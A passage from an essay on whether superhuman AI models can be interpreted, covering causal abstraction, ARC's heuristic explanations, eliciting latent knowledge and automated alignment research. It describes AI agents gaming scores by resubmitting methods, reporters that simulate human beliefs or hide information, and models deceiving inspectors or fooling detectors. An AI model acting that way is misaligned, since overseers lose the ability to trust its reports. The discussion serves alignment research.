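Two models' representations can agree well above chance and still mostly differ. Suppose a researcher takes 10,000 captioned photographs and lists the 10 nearest neighbours of each photograph in a vision model and of each caption in a language model. If the models were unrelated, the two lists for each pair would share about 0.01 neighbours on average, since 10 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.01. If they actually share 2 on average, the agreement is 200 times chance, but 8 of the 10 neighbours are still different.

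*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement between models about relations, such as which inputs are closer together, from agreement about actual distances. Earlier measures had mixed the two. Each can be measured among nearby inputs or across the whole set. After calibration, the paper found robust convergence in relations at both scales. Stricter comparisons of distances showed weaker alignment, which also rose less with capability.

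Suppose one model puts "dog" at distance 1 from "wolf", 2 from "cat" and 9 from "car", while in another the distances are 3, 4 and 5. The order is the same in both models, but the distances are very different. This matters for concepts because a feature usually fires when an activation is far enough along some direction. The first model has a wide gap between the animals and the car, where a threshold could easily fall, but the second doesn't. Models could therefore rank similarities the same way and still group inputs differently.

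*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) examined language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models resembled each other more than trained ones did, with CKA scores of 0.864 and 0.612. The researchers attribute much of the similarity to the networks' shared architecture, and think that training makes them diverge as each develops its own specialised circuits. The convergence they found was concentrated in the layers that process the input, before the model computes an answer. If activation size also inflated these scores, the true gap might be smaller or larger. Even so, the similarity between untrained networks can't have been learned from data.

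In the same study, models resembled each other most on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. This slightly supports Olah's view, because models that resemble each other when they fail might diverge as they learn to succeed. But the result comes from comparing easier and harder problems, and the forecast is about what happens as models improve.

All three of these 2026 studies compare models with one another. Two models could agree closely because they converged on a concept that no person has, which would make both harder for people to interpret. People would have less to learn, though, because a concept they learned for one model would carry over to the next.

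A company might therefore want to measure how many concepts its successive models share. Hubinger describes work by Olah's team on model diffing, which systematically compares models to find which high-level concepts differ. For the pump models, the researcher could match features by the reports on which they fire. She would also need a baseline, because two autoencoders trained on the same model share only some of their features. Suppose 55 of 100 features from the old model have a match in a second autoencoder for that model, and 50 have a match in the new model. The models then share about nine-tenths (50 of 55) of what the method can detect, and it would be wrong to conclude from the raw figure of 50% that half the concepts were new.

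### The evidence from a model above human level

Unlike these studies of representations, the work on AlphaZero set out to examine a model that outperforms people. AlphaZero never saw human games, so the familiar chess concepts that probes found in its network are good evidence that some human concepts are natural for any strong chess player. They are weak evidence about concepts outside chess, because the rules of chess are the same for everyone and constrain which concepts are useful much more than nature does.

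The overlap the other way was large but incomplete. In the two layers that Schut and colleagues used, representing AlphaZero's games took about 5% and 3% more independent directions than representing human games. More than 5% of AlphaZero's concepts could be new, because new concepts could combine directions that human games also use in new ways.

These results fit the rising part of Olah's curve and, more loosely, the falling part. AlphaZero plays far above human level, yet the grandmasters' gains suggest that people can learn some of its unfamiliar concepts. This would be surprising if its concepts had become alien as soon as it passed human level, although the researchers probably filtered out any alien ones before the lessons.

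Unlike AlphaZero, language models learn mainly from human writing. Human concepts help predict what people write whether or not those concepts are natural, so finding them in a language model doesn't show that a mind without human texts would have them. It does give some reason for optimism that successors trained the same way will have them too. If a successor learned more of its skill by trial and error, as AlphaZero did, its training would be less likely to preserve human concepts where others worked better. To forecast whether the pump model's successors will share human concepts, it would therefore help to know how much of their skill came from mechanics' reports and how much from predicting which pumps failed.

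## What can count as an explanation that no person follows

If the pump model's successors use concepts that mechanics can't learn in time, researchers could stop requiring that a person follow the explanation, but they would then need a standard that a computer can apply. Researchers have proposed several, and none depends on Explanatory Optimism, the hope that people can understand whatever matters in a model. The proposals differ in what a successful explanation would let someone conclude.

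### Matching the model step by step

One such standard comes from Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who require a faithful explanation to match the model's activations at each layer. A researcher could write the explanation as a program, run it and the model on the same 10,000 reports, and compare the numbers without anyone knowing what they mean. A good match would show that the program goes through the same stages as the model on those reports, but not that it does so on others.

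A copy of the model's weights would pass this test perfectly but explain nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore also want an explanation to compress the model in a way that helps someone understand it. They note that a zip file generally gives no more understanding than the original file. This requirement involves a person again, because what helps depends on the reader's concepts. Someone also has to decide how to measure a match, and variance explained can be a poor choice, as in the invented medical model.

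### Predicting what happens after a swap

Causal abstraction sets a stricter test, in which the explanation has to predict what happens when researchers change the model's activations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a network that sees two pairs of shapes and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. A candidate algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, whether the second pair matches, and whether those two answers agree.

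Suppose the network sees two squares, then a star and a moon. Only the squares match, so the right answer is no. Researchers then run the network on an input whose second pair does match, and copy into the original run only the part of the activation that they think records the second pair. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should change to yes. The swap score, or interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm would give. The algorithm's variables don't need names, so the test could in principle certify that an unfamiliar variable does a particular job.

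The difficulty is choosing which part of the activation to copy. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) makes explicit that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a matching between the algorithm's variables and parts of the network. A variable rarely has its own neurons, so researchers first use a mathematical map to convert the activation into a new set of numbers, make the swap there, and convert back. A rotation is a simple map of this kind, like giving a position by its distance along two diagonal streets instead of north and east. In a network trained on the shapes puzzle, researchers couldn't find the algorithm in groups of neurons, but they found it after a rotation.

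Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if any reversible map is allowed, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, under a few assumptions that they consider reasonable. The most important are that an activation preserves everything about its input, and that some activation produces each possible output. In effect, an unlimited map can produce the fit by itself, by recognising the input, looking up what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and picking an activation that makes the network give that answer.

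Their experiments went further than the theorem by using networks that couldn't do the task. In one test, the model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to name Juana. Language models with random weights can't do this, but a flexible enough map gave them a swap score of 100% for an algorithm that solves it. Maps limited to rotations and similar operations came close to a perfect score only once the model had finished training. This is a reason to prefer the limited maps, but a model may still store its concepts in a form that they can't find. Geiger and colleagues knew of no variable in a large pretrained language model that required a more complicated map, although there are examples in small networks.

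The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised the same problem decades ago. They argued that almost any physical object would count as running almost any program if the mapping between them were loose enough. Geiger and colleagues think researchers can best judge which mappings to allow by checking whether the resulting explanations generalise and predict.

Even limited maps can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra neuron that records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, but that no later layer reads. Its value, $g$, is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman. Later layers do read another number, $n$, and write "is" when it is −1 and "are" when it is 1. A simple map could store $g$ and $n - g$, which are −1 and 0 for "the man". If researchers replace the first with its value for "the woman", the pair becomes 1 and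 0. Converting back gives $n = 0 + 1 = 1$, so the model writes "are". The swap makes the model appear to choose the verb by gender, although it never does. Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such features in real models, in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

Running the model without any swap would show that the invented gender rule is wrong, because the model still writes "is" after "the woman". But suppose that in every test report, pumps with discoloured oil also have noisy bearings, and the model uses only the noise. A rule about oil would then match the model's ordinary recommendations, and the same trick would make it match the swaps too. To rule out the oil rule, the researcher would need reports of pumps with discoloured oil and quiet bearings, but for a concept that no person has, she wouldn't know which reports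 to look for.

A perfect swap score can also leave open which part of the network holds each of the explanation's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under every corresponding intervention, but that locating the variables requires a further condition, which ties each variable to its own part of the network.

### The shortest description

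A copy of the weights and an over-flexible map are both long, so a limit on length would count against both. One standard is to prefer the explanation with the smallest total length, counting both the explanation and a description of whatever it leaves unexplained. Length is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer.

A computer that minimises an explanation's length will depart from human vocabulary whenever new terms make the explanation shorter. Suppose an explanation has to mention the pump feature's concept 20 times. If each mention takes 60 bits in familiar terms, the total is 1,200 bits. If defining a new term takes 300 bits and each use takes 10, the total falls to 500. The shortest explanation of a capable model would therefore probably contain many new terms, and their definitions might use other new terms.

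A short description can show that a pattern is real. There are fewer than $2^{41}$ descriptions of 40 bits or less, but $2^{1024}$ possible records of 1,024 yes-or-no answers. If the answers came from fair coin flips, the chance that any description this short would reproduce them is below $2^{-983}$. But no program can find the shortest description of arbitrary data, so researchers can rarely know they have found it. The shortest description of the answers may also have nothing to do with how the network works. If the network always answers yes, "always yes" describes its answers in a few bits but doesn't explain why it gives them.

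### Proofs that use the network's structure

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues trained a small language-model-style network on a simple algorithmic task and proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety and supported the project, describes the results in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. Checking every input gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest proof, while a one-line proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0%. Proofs that use more of the network's structure give a tighter bound for the same length than a simple trade-off between these two extremes would.

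On this view, someone understands a network to the extent that they can give a short proof of a tight bound on its performance. Suppose a tiny pump model reads ten yes-or-no answers. Proving a bound by checking every possible input takes $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ cases. If the researcher first proves that the model ignores seven of the answers, only 8 cases remain. A computer could check the whole proof, which would still cover every input.

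ARC doubts that such guarantees will ever be practical for large networks, because a proof has to cover the worst possible combination of all the interactions in the network. Suppose 100 interactions each push a total up or down by 0.1, and the model's answer changes only if together they push it down by 5 or more. A proof that uses no other information about them has to allow for a downward push of 10, so it can't rule out a change in the answer. If the directions are effectively random, the chance of a downward push of 5 or more is less than one in a million.

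### An account of surprise

ARC proposes explanations that give good estimates without certainty. A heuristic explanation starts from the assumption that the parts of a system are unrelated, except where someone has pointed out a relation, and gives a best guess from there. For example, mathematicians haven't proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but nobody has found a pattern that favours any digit, so one tenth is the best guess. Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation may have to change if someone finds more structure.

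ARC measures the quality of such an explanation by adding two amounts of surprise:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The surprise of the explanation counts the things in it that happened to work out for no apparent reason. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the observed behaviour still is. An event with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so an event with an even chance has 1 bit and a certain event has 0 bits.

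Suppose all 1,024 of a network's yes-or-no outputs are yes. With no explanation, each yes has an even chance and takes 1 bit to encode.

| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits of surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| A list of all the outputs | 1,024 | 0 | 1,024 |
| 5 bits that make each yes 90% likely | 5 | 156 | 161 |
| 40 bits that make each yes certain | 40 | 0 | 40 |

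The list explains nothing, because it takes as many bits to write down as it removes in surprise. The 40-bit explanation saves 984 bits. ARC would accept a list if no other explanation had a lower total of length plus remaining surprise, as might happen when a network has memorised unrelated facts.

ARC gives the example of a circuit of logic gates that takes 8 yes-or-no inputs and outputs "true" for all 256 combinations. Without an explanation, this leaves 256 bits unexplained. The circuit has two halves, joined by a gate that outputs "true" if either half does. Describing only that gate takes 1 bit and makes "true" 75% likely if its inputs are random. The total, which adds the bits in the explanation to the bits still unexplained, falls to about 107. Comparing the halves gate by gate takes 22 more bits and shows that they always give opposite outputs. One of them must then be true, so nothing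 is left unexplained and the total is 23 bits.

A computer can do this arithmetic without knowing what any part of the explanation means, but the result depends on which outputs count as surprising. If people had reason to expect that a network of this kind outputs yes 99% of the time, the 1,024 outputs would take only about 15 bits to describe without an explanation, and the 40-bit explanation would be worse than none. Random gates supply a natural starting expectation for the circuit, but somebody has to justify one for a trained network.

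ARC's *Competing with sampling*, on its work in 2025, says that the explanations may be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to estimate how often the model does something harmful. Suppose a harmful output requires three independent conditions, each with a chance of one in a million. The chance of all three is one in $10^{18}$, too small to measure by running the model. But someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the chance of each one separately, with about 3 million runs in total.

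ARC's standard for success is that the algorithm should estimate a model's average output at least as accurately as running the model on random inputs for the same computing time. An explanation could meet this standard by simply stating the average, so ARC requires good estimates across many randomly chosen questions. The summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that this standard could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. But the standard also requires the algorithm to deduce its estimates from the network's structure, and ARC has not yet formally defined such deduction.

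So far the evidence comes from untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights without running them. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The method relies on the weights being random, and ARC expects trained networks to be much harder.

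A participant in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raised a problem that would remain even if the method worked on trained networks. An explanation of limited size has to leave things out, and a model's hidden plan to misbehave later may contribute nothing to its current performance. The method would need some basis for using bits to describe the plan while leaving out other details that are equally irrelevant to performance. A researcher who had returned to ARC replied that the organisation's answers were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025, but might not be more comforting.

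### Checking a result without understanding it

Mathematics already has results that computers have checked but people may not yet understand. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it was publishing 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. According to The Next Web, OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

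To check a proof that hasn't been formalized, a mathematician has to understand the argument. With a Lean proof, she can be confident that the theorem is true without knowing why. She still has to understand the formal statement of the theorem, because Lean would accept a flawless proof of the wrong statement, but the statement might be only 20 lines long when the proof is 100,000.

*Research update towards a law of iterated expectations* compares ARC's estimating algorithm to a program that checks proofs, except that the algorithm gives an estimate that each new argument can change, rather than accepting or rejecting. The paper's example is estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120. With no information, the best guess is 4.5 for each of the 20 digits, or 90 in total. Given an argument showing that the digit for 101 is 5, the estimate becomes $5 + 19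 \times 4.5 = 90.5$. A second argument, showing that the digit for 102 is 4, changes it back to 90.

A person responsible for the pump model could use either kind of program when the claim is easy to state. For example, the claim "the model recommends replacement whenever the recorded pressure is above 9 bar" refers only to a number in the report and the model's output. An explanation could establish this claim using a thousand variables that no person understands, just as the Lean proof establishes a theorem.

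### Where human terms have to come in

It is much harder to state whether a model is pursuing a harmful aim. Suppose an explanation establishes that the model acts to keep its variable 812 high. This is harmless if the variable tracks whether pumps are working safely, and harmful if it tracks how much the inspectors trust the model, whether or not they should. The explanation could predict every output without showing which of these the variable tracks. Harm is a human concept, so an explanation with no human terms can't by itself answer a question about harm.

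The same objection applies to ARC's idea of detecting anomalies. Researchers would explain how the model behaves on reports they trust, then flag any new report on which that explanation does not account for the model's behaviour. Filan (2023) and ARC's Mark Xu discuss the problem of relating such anomalies to bad behaviour. A flag might mean that the model is favouring one supplier's pumps, or just that the company has opened its first desalination plant.

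A defender can reply that the explanation doesn't need human terms throughout, and that one reliable link to a few human concepts may be enough. In ARC's proposal, the link is a catastrophe detector, a program that classifies the model's output as catastrophic or not. The rest of the explanation is used only to estimate how often the detector would flag an output, and people never have to read it.

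The pump model could have a simpler link. Suppose researchers can reliably tell from its activations whether it predicts that a pump will fail. If it predicts a failure but recommends keeping the pump and doesn't mention the danger, something is wrong, whether the prediction comes from vibration or from a concept that no mechanic will ever learn.

But the link has to hold in the cases that people would be worst at checking. Suppose a model could do harm in 1,000 ways and the detector recognises 990 of them. If the company trains the model until the detector stops firing, training may remove the 990 and leave the other 10. An estimate that the detector fires once in a billion outputs would then be correct, but the detector would miss all the remaining harm. The detector therefore needs to catch every serious harm the model could still do after being trained against it, and 99% accuracy on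 a test set isn't enough. ARC acknowledges that a model smarter than its detector could find ways to fool it, and hopes to fix this partly by getting models to reveal what they know, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge.

The link also has to track the concept itself, not people's opinion of it. A detector trained on inspectors' judgements might learn to recognise what looks dangerous to inspectors. It would then miss dangers that the model detects but inspectors can't see, and those are the cases that require an incomprehensible explanation.

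A link to the model's internals also has to show what the model uses. The gender neuron carried correct information but had no effect on the model's verbs. Researchers would have to show that the model's recommendation depends on the variable they call its expectation of failure, using swaps on reports unlike the ones they used to find it. They would also have to repeat this for each successor model, since the next one may not represent this variable in the same place.

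Researchers can check the model's expectations about the pumps by waiting to see which pumps fail, but they can't check for a harmful aim this way until the model acts on it. Evidence for a link to "the model intends to mislead the inspectors" would therefore have to come from cases where researchers already know the model's intentions, such as models they have deliberately trained to deceive. They would then have to show that the link also holds in models that learned to deceive in some other way.

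## Whether AI interpreters can remove the limit with more experiments

Repeating all this work for each successor model would be less daunting if AI systems did most of it, and Hubinger suggested in 2019 that they might. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, he presents Olah's forecast that interpretation gets harder beyond human level, but he thinks this fall in interpretability results only from using a human overseer. With an amplified overseer, roughly a person with AI assistants to help them judge, he thinks interpretability might keep rising or level off at a high level.

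In one version of this idea, people come to understand one model well enough to trust it as an interpreter. That model explains its successor to them, the successor explains the next model, and so on. Neighbouring models presumably share most of their concepts, so each explanation has to cover only part of the gap between people and the most capable model.

### What a chain loses

Suppose people want to understand a model five generations ahead of them, and each generation rewrites the explanation in terms that the one below can follow. The explanation then goes through five translations. If each keeps 95% of what matters, the share that reaches people is

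$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

Of 1,000 concepts that the model relies on, about 774 arrive intact.

This assumes that the losses are random, but they would probably fall on the least familiar concepts. If 50 of the 1,000 concepts are superhuman, a translator could convey the other 950 perfectly and garble those 50. That single link would keep 95% of the concepts but lose all the superhuman ones, which the chain was meant to convey.

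Other AI systems could check each link, but this helps only if the checkers make different mistakes. Suppose three checkers each miss 10% of false explanations. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of false explanations get past all three. If they are copies that miss the same explanations, 10% do. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) predicts that the errors of AI researchers will be more correlated than those of human researchers, because the AI systems share weights, data and training processes. It also predicts that their mistakes will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch, since training for approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice.

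The fourth model could read the fifth model's activations and explain them to people directly, without the relay, but that explanation would have to bridge the whole gap between the fifth model and people in one step, which the chain was supposed to avoid. People would also be trusting the fourth model because of what the third told them about it, and the third because of what the second told them. If each of five such judgements has an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is again 77%.

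### A translator and a simulator

The chain also depends on each interpreter reporting what the next model represents, and not what people would expect to hear. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train for this. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond by operating machinery too complicated for its owners to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Some sequences would hack the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond after a thief has taken it. A predictor that forecasts the video correctly in such a case must somehow represent the hacking.

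The owners therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's activations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters this training could produce. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

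| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label the case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it after hacking the camera undetectably | No | No | Yes | No |

Let $C$ be the cases that people can label correctly, $y(x)$ the label for case $x$, $T$ and $S$ the answers of the translator and the simulator, and $\ell$ the penalty for a wrong answer. Then

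$$\sum_{x \in C}\big[\ell(T(x), y(x)) - \ell(S(x), y(x))\big] = 0$$

because every term is zero. The sum stays at zero whether $C$ contains a thousand cases or a billion, so more data of this kind can't favour the translator. It can favour the simulator, because people make mistakes. If they mislabel 1,000 of a million cases, the translator loses points on all 1,000, while a perfect simulator reproduces the mistakes and loses none.

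Training might still happen to find the translator. The predictor already represents what is going on, and translating that representation may be the most natural way to answer questions. But the translation gets longer as the predictor's concepts differ more from people's, while simulating a person gets no harder. So superhuman concepts probably make training more likely to find the simulator.

### Better data, and a contest

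Christiano and colleagues also consider collecting data in which a person operates the machinery, tries to fool other people, and then labels the result. A human can think of perhaps 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and the operator might use number 9 while the observers are checking numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that imitates the observers would get some of these answers wrong. A reporter that checks for all 100 weaknesses would get them right, but it would still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

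The next proposal, which is similar to the chain of interpreters, is for AI assistants to help people learn new things about the world so that human operators can label harder cases. Christiano and colleagues argue that even if the assistants are honest, training a network may be a more efficient way to acquire knowledge than anything resembling science. For example, a future program might predict how proteins fold, but a model that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might take far more resources to train. The assistants would then always lag behind the model they are supposed to explain, unless developers put far more resources into explanation than into the model itself.

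People could also adopt whatever model of the world predicts best instead of doing the science themselves. But the best model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "thief", so people wouldn't know how to use it to answer their questions. Christiano and colleagues hope that someone who studied such a model might suddenly see how it relates to everyday things, perhaps within a few years. They aren't satisfied with this, because they can't yet say how anyone would recognise a correct match.

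These counterexamples show that a method can fail, but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want one that keeps working however capable models become. A company that has to interpret next year's model might accept a weaker guarantee.

The centre then offered prizes for better ideas and, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, received 197 proposals and awarded 32 of them \$5,000 to \$20,000. The winning ideas survived the counterexamples already on its list, but the centre found new counterexamples to the main families of proposals. One proposal penalises a reporter that changes its answer a lot when the predictor's activations change only a little. This could go wrong if the predictor stores its view of the world as a list of sentences, because inserting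 "not" barely changes a sentence but greatly changes the world it describes.

The most popular family of contest proposals trains the reporter to be useful to another AI system, usually one that guesses the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers. Natural language autoencoders, developed several years later, work similarly. The contest's counterexample was a reporter that hides information in its phrasing, or in arbitrary answers to questions that people can't settle. The paraphrase and translation tests by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues guard mainly against information hidden in phrasing.

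### What later attempts found

Much of the later work looks for truth directly in a model's activations. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) posed the problem of answering yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", from the activations alone, without using labels or trusting the model's own answers.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then tested whether probes could still recover the right answer from the activations. They measured how often each method ranked a true answer above a false one. The models' outputs did worse on this measure when "Bob" appeared, and the best probe recovered 89% of the loss. For example, if the outputs ranked 90% of pairs correctly without "Bob" and 50%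 with it, the probe would rank about 86% correctly with it. On questions harder than those used to train the probe, it recovered 75% of the loss.

This is encouraging, because the probe had to generalize to harder questions than those it was trained on. But people knew the answers to the harder questions too, and the models had learned the truth before they were trained to misreport it. The study is good evidence that a model can represent a familiar fact while saying something else, but it doesn't test whether a probe trained on familiar facts would work on facts that only the model can establish.

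*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method that uses no human labels. The method searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. To find its limits, the researchers invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, as they expected, because the model had no reason to connect quality with the sun. In the paper's gender-prediction task, the models were far better than people, who labeled correctly only 60% of the time. Showing the models the human labels didn't bring out all of their ability.

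The poems show why such methods are risky for unfamiliar concepts. The methods find whatever distinction stands out most to the model, which could be something other than truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) names this as a challenge for data in which some other property is more prominent than truth and people can't detect it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) instead tells the model during training how strong the current oversight is, then asks for the behaviour that would suit an ideal evaluator. People can produce the data for this, but the model has to extrapolate beyond the strongest real evaluator. It could extrapolate to the truth or to what a very attentive person would believe, so both the translator and the simulator remain possible.

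### What AI researchers can do when there is a score

AI systems are already good at research when a computer can score the result. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) described an agent that made language models less prone to flattery and political bias with little human help. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to use a weak model to supervise the training of a stronger one. It concluded that automated research is already practical where outcomes can be graded, and that the main bottleneck is now designing the evaluations.

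In the largest test so far, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, August 2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behaviour to reduce in small language models, including deception, flattery and invented facts. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods, trying each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and sharing their results. A method's score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that it closed, averaged over three to five tests so that a zero on any test made the whole score zero. Methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities didn't count.

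The best methods closed from 26% of the gap (for flattery) to 96% (for exploiting loopholes in a task). They also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference.

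Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, whereas the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and that the ideas of six researchers closed 20%, but the human figure is an average over single attempts. The agents' advantage over the best human idea for deception was only 20%. Still, the experiment shows that AI agents can make steady progress on real safety problems at about \$4 an hour each.

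In another part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 improved an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65% of the gap to perfect behaviour, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is one link of a chain in which a weaker model works on a stronger one. But Sonnet only had to create training examples that improved a score, and did not have to explain anything about Opus.

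A monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could do more damage, and that their results may not carry over to tasks that are hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge.

### Whether superhuman concepts have a score

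Automated interpretability can already be scored without people, and an agent could raise those scores by trial and error. But labels that only another model can follow would not help people understand the model being studied.

To reward explanations that people can use, the score has to include tests on people, like the prediction test for mechanics. Suppose AI agents try 150 lessons on the pump feature, each with 10 mechanics for two hours. At \$150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers, the mechanics would cost \$450,000, while five agents working for 48 hours would cost about \$960. The study would also need 1,500 mechanics, because someone who has already learned the concept can't be used to test another lesson.

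Testing each lesson on one mechanic would take less work but would favor lessons that scored well by chance. Suppose all 150 lessons are useless and every mechanic has a 66% chance of being right on each of 100 reports. The best score would typically be about 78 or 79, because it is the highest of 150 noisy scores. Researchers could test the winning lesson again on new mechanics, but the agents would have spent most of their effort pursuing differences caused by chance.

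Kim and colleagues say that teaching by conversation is hard to improve by trial and error without involving people. A language model that stands in for the learner may follow an explanation that a human learner, such as a mechanic, would not, especially if the model shares the interpreter's training. The agents would then be optimising their explanations for models rather than for people.

Existing records of automated research suggest that this would happen often. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three case studies at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, found that agents often try to improve measures that don't match the spirit of the task. The runs were also hard to check afterwards, because each produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-filled changes, and researchers who read the logs often formed wrong impressions.

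### Experimental or conceptual

The case for more experiments is that researchers can measure teaching by whether learners improve, prediction by whether learners anticipate the model on new cases, and transfer by whether the concept helps them with another task, such as spotting pumps that are about to fail. If these tests are valid, the main obstacle is cost, which cheaper lessons or better stand-ins would reduce. The August study shows how quickly agents can work once a score exists.

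The opposing view is that any score judged by people rewards a convincing translation. An agent that tries 150 explanations and keeps the one readers find clearest is selecting for clarity, and the human simulator is as clear as an explanation can be. The agent also would not discover from inside the experiment that it was using the wrong score. In the online discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one contributor compares this to aviation in the 1980s and 1990s, when autopilots met their specifications but aircraft still flew into the ground because nobody had asked whether meeting the specifications was enough. Researchers outside the engineering teams had to introduce the idea that pilots might be confused about what the autopilot was doing.

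Both sides are partly right, because "judged by people" covers two different tests. If readers rate an explanation, the score measures how persuasive it is. If they use it to predict whether a feature fires, their predictions can be checked against the network, and a persuasive but false explanation will produce wrong predictions. The objection is therefore much stronger against ratings than against predictions. Checking against the network only works for questions about the network itself. It can show whether variable 812 is high on a new report, but not whether a high value is harmless. For questions like that, people need a reporter they can trust in cases they can't check, and the equation above applies again.

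Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some research only has to improve a number. Ordinary science needs more judgement, but experiments eventually settle most disputes. In conceptual research, people can only think and argue, and their record of reaching agreement that way is poor. Carlsmith is therefore most worried about automating conceptual research. But he argues that automated empirical researchers could help a great deal, because they could test ways of evaluating research that people can't judge directly. They could run large numbers of experiments on AI-assisted oversight, study how models behave in unfamiliar situations, and scale up interpretability.

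The argument is plausible, and some conceptual questions have already become empirical. As models improved, for example, researchers became able to test ideas about deceptive AI that had been pure theory. However, Carlsmith aims to automate research at the level of the best human experts, and he explicitly sets aside the problem of evaluating strongly superhuman work. His own example shows why that problem is harder. A large team of average online workers probably could not judge a new string theory paper, even if someone split the job into small pieces and let AI systems debate the details. String theorists might be in the same position with superhuman string theory.

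People who expect little from human-led interpretability can still have some hope for automated researchers. They may think that today's tools miss too much, and that nobody can prove a hidden mechanism is absent without knowing how much of the model they have understood. But AI systems might do thousands of years' worth of expert work before anyone builds a model far beyond human ability. These systems could examine every feature in detail, or make a discovery that human researchers wouldn't have reached. This possibility justifies uncertainty more than confidence, because nobody has a good way to forecast what so much research would find, or whether the AI researchers would choose to work on interpretability.

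### An experiment to separate the two views

A new board game would avoid several of these difficulties. Researchers would invent the rules and train language models through self-play until the models were far better than people with 20 hours of practice. There would be no books about the game, so an AI interpreter couldn't rely on existing human explanations. The public would all be beginners, so new learners would be easy to find. Researchers could settle a question such as "Will this piece survive?" by having strong programs play the position out.

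The researchers would then collect two sets of 100 positions. In the open set, practised players judge correctly whether the piece will survive. In the sealed set, the players judge wrongly and the model judges correctly. AI interpreters would read the model's activations and write lessons for beginners. They would receive scores only from the open set, because people studying a successor model could check only the easy cases. The researchers would test each lesson on the sealed set without telling the interpreters the result.

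Someone who had learned the players' way of judging would get nearly every sealed position wrong, while someone guessing would get half of them right. Here are invented results for the two views.

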